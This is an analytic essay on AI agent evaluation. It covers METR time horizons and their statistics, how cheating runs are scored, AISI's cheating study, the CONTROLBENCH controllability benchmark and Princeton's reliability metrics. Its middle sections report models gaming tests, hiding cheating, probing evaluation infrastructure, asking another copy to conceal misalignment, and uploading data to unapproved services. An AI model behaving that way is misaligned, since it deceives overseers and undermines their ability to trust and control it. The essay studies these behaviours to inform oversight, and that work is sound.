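Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. On the enlarged suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old one. Some models' horizons changed much more, with GPT-5 rising from 138 minutes to 214 and one version of GPT-4 falling from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

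### Why longer tasks require reliability

The time horizon is partly a measure of reliability, although most people treat it as a measure of capability. A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Raising its per-step success rate to 99.9% would raise its completion rate to 90%.

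Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better logical reasoning, tool use and recovery from mistakes. They read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, compared with two of o1's. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4, though its failures were on harder tasks.

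The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in 2025. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord observed that METR's early data fit a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Under this model, an agent that fails half as often per minute of human work has twice the time horizon. Because only a lower failure rate can lengthen the horizon, reliability in this sense would not be separate from capability as METR measures it.

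However, the time horizon doesn't reflect how much damage a failure does. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. An agent that fails by wiping a disk gets the same mark as one that stops and reports that it is stuck. The score also leaves out controllability, since the agents work alone until they finish or reach a limit on time or text. The inbox agent that ignored Summer Yue's orders could have had a long time horizon.

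### Claude Opus 4.5 at 50%, 80% and 99%

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, METR gave it a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, the longest it had measured. At 80% the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Ord's half-life model would have predicted a much longer one:

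$$289 \times \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 93 \text{ minutes}.$$

The same model predicts about four minutes at 99%. But its prediction for 80% is already off by a factor of more than three, so the 99% figure deserves little trust.

A logistic curve can pass through both of METR's figures. The 80% horizon is 27/289 of the 50% horizon, which requires $\beta \approx 0.585$. The 99% horizon is then

$$289 \times \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1/0.585} \approx 0.11 \text{ minutes},$$

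or about seven seconds. Another candidate is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age. It replaces $t/h$ in the half-life formula with $(t/h)^{\kappa}$, and passes through both points if $\kappa \approx 0.48$.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
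| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 95% | 21 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

At a 99% success rate, the longest estimate is about 100 times the shortest. Even the two curves that agree at both 50% and 80% differ by a factor of nearly three there, and METR has too little data at high success rates to show which is more accurate.

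The starting figures are also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 289 minutes ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the later estimate from the larger task suite was 320. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The mistake had made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The 27-minute figure predates the correction and was probably somewhat low. Any 99% horizon calculated from it would be too low by a larger factor.

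A few failures on easy tasks can also change the whole curve. METR tested this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper. The 50% horizon shouldn't fall when an agent does better on easy tasks and no worse on hard ones.

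Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and in one of METR's alternative models they fail at least one run in 200 however short the task is. If an agent's true failure rate on even the shortest tasks were above one in 100, it would have no 99% horizon. So anyone deciding how long a job to give an unattended agent should test it on the kind of job they have in mind, rather than calculate a high-reliability horizon from its 50% and 80% scores.

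The choice of curve matters less at lower success rates. The alternatives METR considered reasonable changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares logistic and exponential curves on a collection of mathematical programming problems and finds that they rank models in nearly the same order and give broadly similar horizons.

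### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Success falls more slowly on long tasks than the half-life model predicts. In February 2026, Ord took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, and he gave up his earlier suggestion of a constant failure rate. Whether he is right matters to anyone supervising agents. If most failures happen early, a supervisor can relax after the first hour, but if mistakes accumulate, the later hours need more attention.

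Zhao shows that the time-horizon curve cannot settle this, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its risk of failure stays constant during each task, but its half-life is ten hours on the easy tasks and ten minutes on the hard ones. The agent fails about 26% of ten-minute tasks. Lengthening the tasks from 100 minutes to 110 reduces its successes by only about 1%, because it was already failing nearly all of the hard ones. The curve therefore flattens as it would if the risk fell during each task.

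Running an agent more than once on the same task gives some evidence of whether its risk of failure stays constant during a task. If the risk is constant, the chance of succeeding twice on a 30-minute task should equal the chance of succeeding once on a 60-minute task. If the risk rises during a task, the chance of succeeding on the 60-minute task is lower.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence that risk falls. For the five most capable models in the older data, the results suggested that it rises. Most of the leading models in the newer data showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a 60-minute task is like a longer version of a 30-minute task. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. Experiments that vary the length of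 a single task would be more informative. For now, supervisors have no good reason to watch agents less closely after the first hour.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and some commentators reacted with alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is "a low bar". He argued that Mythos might have nearly exhausted METR's tasks at that level but had plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%. In his view, reliability is the main problem with generative AI, and a chart of 50% success does not address it "at all".

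METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks. These tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and faulty tasks would distort the results. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on one task in 50, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. By the 3/n rule, showing that an agent fails no more than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent runs without a failure, and METR's suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

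METR's practical point is sound, but it doesn't answer Marcus's objection. Even if horizons at every success rate double equally fast, those at higher success rates stay far behind the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of 15 months at 131 days per doubling. Its 99% horizon would be about two years behind under a constant failure rate and about four under the logistic curve. So METR could be right about the trend, and we still might not know when agents will be able to do a five-hour job 99 times out of 100.

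An agent tends to either succeed or fail consistently on a given task, even when the task's length is close to the agent's 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the runs in 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if every run had been independent. An agent's owner can therefore predict many of its failures, but only on kinds of job they have already tried it on.

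People don't always succeed either. Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 human attempts on the two suites that contain nearly all their longer tasks, and 286 of those attempts (51%) succeeded. A perfect success rate is therefore the wrong standard for agents. But METR's testers were outsiders working as fast as they could, whereas an employee who gets stuck can usually ask a colleague or move a deadline.

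### The dispute over human times

The horizon can only be as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it, which vary widely. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the larger suite rely on an expert estimate. Witkin argues that METR's sample of people is also very small and biased towards its researchers' peers.

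The most serious problem with METR's measurements may be that its professionals were new to each project. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintained METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises people to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer.

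METR averages only successful human attempts, which could make horizons too short. If slower workers give up, the average comes mostly from faster ones, and the task seems shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis in November with the failed human attempts included, and the agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's own check on noise in the human times suggests instead that horizons are too long. The times for its longest tasks are probably overestimates, because a task can rank among the longest through error as well as real difficulty. METR's rough correction lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

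The measured growth rate is more reliable than the individual scores. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If every human completion time is too long by the same factor, all the horizons rise by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. But the measured growth could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

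Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They analysed 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did on all 12 of their measures, but the largest improvements were for older models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted a direct estimate of each model's ability, without converting it into human time, the chart was almost identical to METR's.

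### Tasks longer than 16 hours

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The larger suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of these. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less.

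METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores were probably genuine, since the model was unusually good at a handful of public tasks about making programs run better. Even so, a few tasks accounted for nearly five hours of the result. When METR added Claude Mythos that May, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

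On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that depends on judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

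Training methods probably explain part of this. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, as it can with code and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research question to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The older time-horizon tasks also needed answers that a program could score, so they favoured the kind of work that models could practise most. METR had already found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

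Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a broader criticism, arguing that time horizons greatly overstate the length of the research jobs that agents can do inside AI companies. His evidence includes OpenAI's own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), which put agents' success rate at 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours in October. The growth of METR's horizons can be real even if he is right, but an employer can't assume that an agent with a 16-hour horizon will complete half of the two-day jobs in its own office.

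## Does a result count if the agent broke the rules?

METR marks a run as a failure if its reviewers find that the agent cheated, even when its answer passes the test. In June 2026 that choice changed the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20. OpenAI had given METR the model to test before its release.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software for running agents. In some runs, it obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

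| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the two larger estimates come from extending a curve far beyond the length of the tasks Sol attempted. The longer tasks METR added in November should help with that problem, but they don't determine how to score a run in which the agent cheated.

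For a single task, discarding always gives a result between the other two. If an agent makes $n$ runs, solves the task honestly in $s$ of them and cheats in $c$, its success rates under the three rules are

$$\frac{s}{n} \le \frac{s}{n-c} \le \frac{s+c}{n}.$$

Suppose an agent has two honest successes in six runs and cheats in three others. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the runs with cheating are discarded, and 83% if cheating counts as success. Discarding assumes that the agent would have succeeded honestly in the discarded runs as often as in the others. If agents tend to cheat when they are stuck, discarding those runs overstates the success rate. If an agent cheats in all six runs, discarding them removes the task from the data, which happened to several of the most informative long tasks when Sol cheated.

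Under the standard rule, the 11.3-hour figure could be too low, because the agent may have taken shortcuts on tasks it could have solved properly. It could also be too high, because reviewers may have missed some cheating and counted it as success. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon if the tasks were worded differently.

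The scoring rule can also change which model scores higher. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports that that older OpenAI model scored about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and about 13 when it counted as success. The article is an AI-generated news report relaying an observer's account of METR's results, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are right, GPT-5.4 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours under the standard rule, but would be slightly ahead if its cheating counted as success and Opus's score stayed the same.

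METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak support, because the question was whether Sol had departed from it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

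### Work a user could accept

If a company asks an agent to find out why its accounts don't balance, the agent might alter an entry so that they do. A program that only compares the totals would pass the result, but the company couldn't use it. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent therefore has good reason to prefer METR's standard rule, which tries to count only acceptable work. The rule may even be too lenient for this purpose. An agent that openly gives up wastes one attempt, but an agent that cheats leaves its owner with an unflagged failure. In the earlier calculation, failures of this kind made the more accurate of two agents unprofitable.

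To estimate how often Sol would overstep in ordinary work, OpenAI had it respond to real requests that people had made to an earlier model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service and making up research results. At that rate, a team that gives Sol 50 tasks a day would have such an incident about every eight working days. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model, particularly on long coding jobs, but Transformer points out that highly capable agents are appealing because people don't have to supervise them.

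The owner can't rely on the agent to confess, either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where models must break into simulated systems while staying within a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat some of the time. When staff asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI model to find the cases, and that model may have missed some.

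### Reaching a target by any means

Someone estimating danger has less reason to count cheating as failure. An agent that sabotages a computer network does the same damage whether or not it broke the rules to get in. METR takes this view in its work on risk. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes cheating in METR's own tests among the incidents it considered. Cheating in a run can therefore lower a model's time horizon and also raise METR's estimate of the risk.

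But 270 hours is a poor measure of danger too. An agent that finds a flaw in the test can pass a 20-hour task without being able to do 20 hours of work. This skill is real and worrying because company networks have flaws as well, but it wouldn't help an agent answer an open research question, since there is no hidden answer to find. A time horizon doesn't measure which barriers an agent can get past or whether anyone would notice, which are more useful for estimating danger.

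One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it, and one model was so persistent that it used an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, although AISI believes it could have succeeded against a less secure design. The model never got the answer, so this run would not improve its score under any of METR's three rules.

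METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, the same monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This assumes that a model with those tendencies would be just as easy to catch. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

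Newer models do seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark of 25 scenarios from the security startup Gray Swan, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, however, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Opus 5.5 a rate of 11%, which was still the lowest, and Grok a rate of 78%. A cheating rate evidently depends a good deal on the test. Small rates also add up over many tasks. If an agent cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is

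$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%.$$

### Should disobedience lower a capability score?

Under METR's standard rule, an agent gets credit only for results it reaches within the rules, which makes one form of obedience part of capability. This supports the view that control is part of what "capable" means, at least for useful work.

The same definition could mislead a developer that uses capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has such thresholds, including one for AI that can improve itself. If every act of disobedience lowers the capability score, an agent that often breaks rules will seem further from the threshold than an equally skilled agent that follows them, and may get weaker safeguards. METR avoided this mistake with Sol by refusing to rely on the 11.3-hour figure alone.

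AISI's results are another reason to measure skill and obedience separately. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and suggests that the details of their training matter a great deal. A single score that combined skill and obedience would not show which had changed from one model to the next.

### How CONTROLBENCH tests obedience

In a May 2026 position paper, Li and colleagues argued that developers should treat controllability as an aim in its own right, because alignment does not ensure it. They introduced a benchmark, CONTROLBENCH, to test controllability.

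One objection is that a sufficiently well-aligned agent would obey an order to stop anyway. Li and colleagues reply that people need control most when alignment is imperfect or uncertain. This is a good reply as long as nobody can verify that a model's training has worked. Another objection is that developers already have guardrails, such as filters that block forbidden requests. These usually check one message or action at a time, so a blocked agent may find another way to get the same result. Li and colleagues concede that stronger controls can make an agent less useful and introduce new faults, and that someone has to decide who may override the agent. They think these drawbacks are acceptable where a loss of control would do serious or irreversible harm, but not necessarily in low-risk work.

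CONTROLBENCH has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories of risky behaviour, such as tampering with trusted software or evading monitoring. Each task combines a goal for the agent, a restriction or stop condition, a description of what the agent must not do, and a criterion for judging whether the agent did it. Li and colleagues used AI to generate candidate tasks, often disguising the harmful purpose or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. An AI judge filtered the candidates, and people revised and selected the final set.

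The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that Summer Yue used for her inbox, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. They could edit files, run commands and use the web inside isolated containers that held fake passwords. A second AI model read the full record of each session. If an agent took a dangerous step before refusing, the second model could still count the session as a failure.

Li and colleagues tested an agent with no added safeguards and two with "skills", which are mostly written rules for the agent to follow. One used safety skills from OpenClaw's public collection, and the other selected skills automatically and added new ones after harmful or nearly harmful sessions. The table gives the share of tasks in which each agent carried on towards the forbidden result.

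| Tasks | No added safeguards | Public safety skills | Automatically selected skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access to a system | 75% | 71% | 72% |

The public skills prevented about 45 failures out of 567, and even this small effect is uncertain. The agent without safeguards had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the others had ten minutes and five retries, so part of the improvement could come from having less time to break a restriction. In the category about internal systems, a three-point difference is only four or five tasks.

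The high failure rates are also hard to interpret as disobedience to explicit stop orders like the ones Yue gave her inbox agent. Li and colleagues accepted tasks in which the restriction was only implicit. In one of their examples, the agent has to inspect low-level system information to diagnose a driver conflict, which a human administrator might do without hesitation. In many other tasks, the agent has to recognise that a plausible request is harmful. That tests its judgement, or its resistance to trickery, more than whether it stops when its owner tells it to.

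CONTROLBENCH also doesn't measure whether an agent stays useful when nobody is intervening, which Li and colleagues' definition requires of it. All 900 tasks are high-risk, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. A fairer test would include similar but harmless tasks and count how many the agent completed. The results come from one model, so they cannot show whether newer models obey more reliably.

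The experiment does show fairly well that adding written rules to this agent was not enough to control it. The agents often treated a restriction as a preference rather than an order. Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer that would check each action before the agent could carry it out, log the decision, and keep a stop order in force for the rest of the session. Such a layer might have prevented Yue's agent from deleting messages after it lost her instruction. Li and colleagues have not built it, so they have not measured how often it would stop an agent or how much useful work it would block.

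## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

A time horizon combines skill and reliability in one number, so an increase doesn't by itself show which of them improved. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately. The version of their study published at ICML, a machine learning conference, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steeply over that period, but reliability rose only a little by their measures. They conclude that more capable agents do not automatically become more reliable. That conclusion depends on how they calculate reliability, because a score that partly measures accuracy would not test it fairly.

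### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The group looked at how engineers judge safety-critical systems in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other fields. They found four recurring concerns and used them as the dimensions of reliability. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words a request differently. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The four dimensions have 12 metrics in total, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

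Outcome consistency is probably the metric that matters most to an agent's owner. If an agent solves a task in a share $s$ of its runs, that task contributes

$$(2s - 1)^2,$$

and outcome consistency, written $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average contribution over all the tasks.

A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it exactly half the time. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and both are 60% accurate. One solves the same six tasks on every run, so it scores 1. The other solves each task on three of its five attempts, so each task contributes $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$, and its score is 0.04.

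Researchers also describe this difference with pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ runs, and pass^k, the share that it solves on all $k$. If the agent has an independent chance $p$ of success on each run of a task, its chances of passing these two tests are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
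| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

Five runs are too few to measure outcome consistency precisely, and such a small sample makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every run will succeed three times on some tasks and four or five times on others, so its consistency score will average about 0.23 instead of 0.04.

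An early version of the study, with 14 models, also had a mistake in this metric. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's online dashboard, the old formula overestimated the variation between runs, so every task with mixed results scored below zero and the software raised the score to zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as a task with three, and the old overall scores are just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. In *New Paper*, a post about the early version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75%, which isn't comparable with the corrected figures.

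Three more metrics complete the consistency dimension. Two compare the steps an agent takes in different runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. If an agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests in one run, but runs the tests before reading and editing in another, the two runs match fully on types of action but score 1/3 on order. The third metric measures how much the time and cost of a task vary from run to run.

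Robustness is the ratio of an agent's accuracy under changed conditions to its original accuracy. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45% when users reword their requests, the agent's robustness to rewording is $45/60 = 0.75$. Any ratio above 1 counts as 1.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence in each result from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely those ratings match its actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. The Brier score combines both properties. If $c_i$ is the agent's confidence in result $i$, as a fraction, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over $N$ results

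$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

The agent that always reports 60% would score 0.76.

### Why safety is separate

The safety score is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}),$$

where a violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on its severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of the overall average because rare catastrophes would hardly affect it. But reporting safety separately only partly solves the problem. An agent that causes a catastrophe on 1% of tasks scores $1 - 0.01 \times 1 = 0.99$, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of them, since $1 - 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.99$. Anyone choosing between those agents needs to look at the violations themselves.

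Overall reliability is the average of the other three dimensions, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency dimension and therefore a ninth of the total. If the steady and erratic agents were identical in every other way, their overall scores would differ by only about 0.11.

### How the group tested the agents

The agents worked on two benchmarks. One was a set of 165 GAIA questions, which require several steps of reasoning and tools such as a web browser. In the other, τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds if the bookings and refunds in the airline's database end up correct.

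Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists wrong answer keys, answers that broke the airline's policy, and requests that were impossible because the dates had passed. Such errors distort measurements of reliability as well as accuracy, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

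Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the group turned off deliberate randomness in its output by setting the temperature to zero. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers. To test robustness, the group had GPT-4o reword each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried customer. The group also changed date formats and field names, and injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

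The fault test was milder than the 20% suggests. In the pseudocode that the group published, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then a 50%, then a 70% chance of recovery. An agent would face a lasting fault on only

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021,$$

or about 2% of calls. Most models scored close to 1, but this is weak evidence that they would cope with a real outage.

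The group also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. A folder agents could open contained the correct answers, and in many cases agents directly accessed copies of the benchmark online. Princeton blocked both routes for the final version. It also added a software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Such a fault lowers an agent's accuracy but can raise its outcome consistency, because the agent fails the affected tasks on every run.

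### What improved and what didn't

The table compares three models on the 26 airline tasks, using Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
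| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Calibration and compliance with the rules improved greatly, but outcome consistency barely changed. GPT-5.5 broke a rule on about one task in 16. Its violations had an average severity of 0.6, and a medium violation scores 0.5, so at least some were severe. Across all the models, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

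Progress was slower on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists accuracy of 33.2% for GPT-5.2 and 62.8% for GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Calibration improved from 0.81 to 0.88, while discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76. GPT-5.5's confidence therefore matched its overall success rate more closely than GPT-5.2's did, but was slightly less useful for telling wrong answers from right ones. The GPT-5.2 figures are for the model without extended reasoning, though the group also tested a version with it. The group considers GPT-5.5 no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessors.

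Rewording a request often reduced accuracy more than injecting faults did. On GAIA, scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive agent lost a third of its accuracy because of typos and casual phrasing. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, which makes it harder for an auditor to check their work against a standard procedure.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more. Temperature may also contribute. Users can't set it for the reasoning models, most of which are large, so those models ran with some sampling randomness that many of the smaller models lacked.

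### Are the metrics independent of capability?

The reliability scores on Rabanser and colleagues' dashboard tend to rise with accuracy, although their paper describes all four dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability. Across the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with overall reliability, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Its correlation is 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness. Developers may have improved accuracy and reliability at the same time, but some of the relationship follows from the scoring formulas.

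The Brier score is the clearest case. Suppose an agent reports 100% confidence in every result. Each success adds no error and each failure adds an error of 1, so its Brier score equals its accuracy, as does its calibration score. The agent would seem more predictable whenever it became more accurate, even though its confidence ratings would still contain no information. The most accurate agent on GAIA came close to this. It answered 79.2% of the questions correctly, with a calibration score of 0.79, a Brier score of 0.80 and a discrimination score of 0.57, not far above guessing.

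Accuracy only partly explains predictability. GPT-5.2 answered only a third of the GAIA questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.78, because it gave low confidence ratings to many of its failures. Discrimination is the best metric for an owner deciding which results to check, and it doesn't necessarily rise with accuracy.

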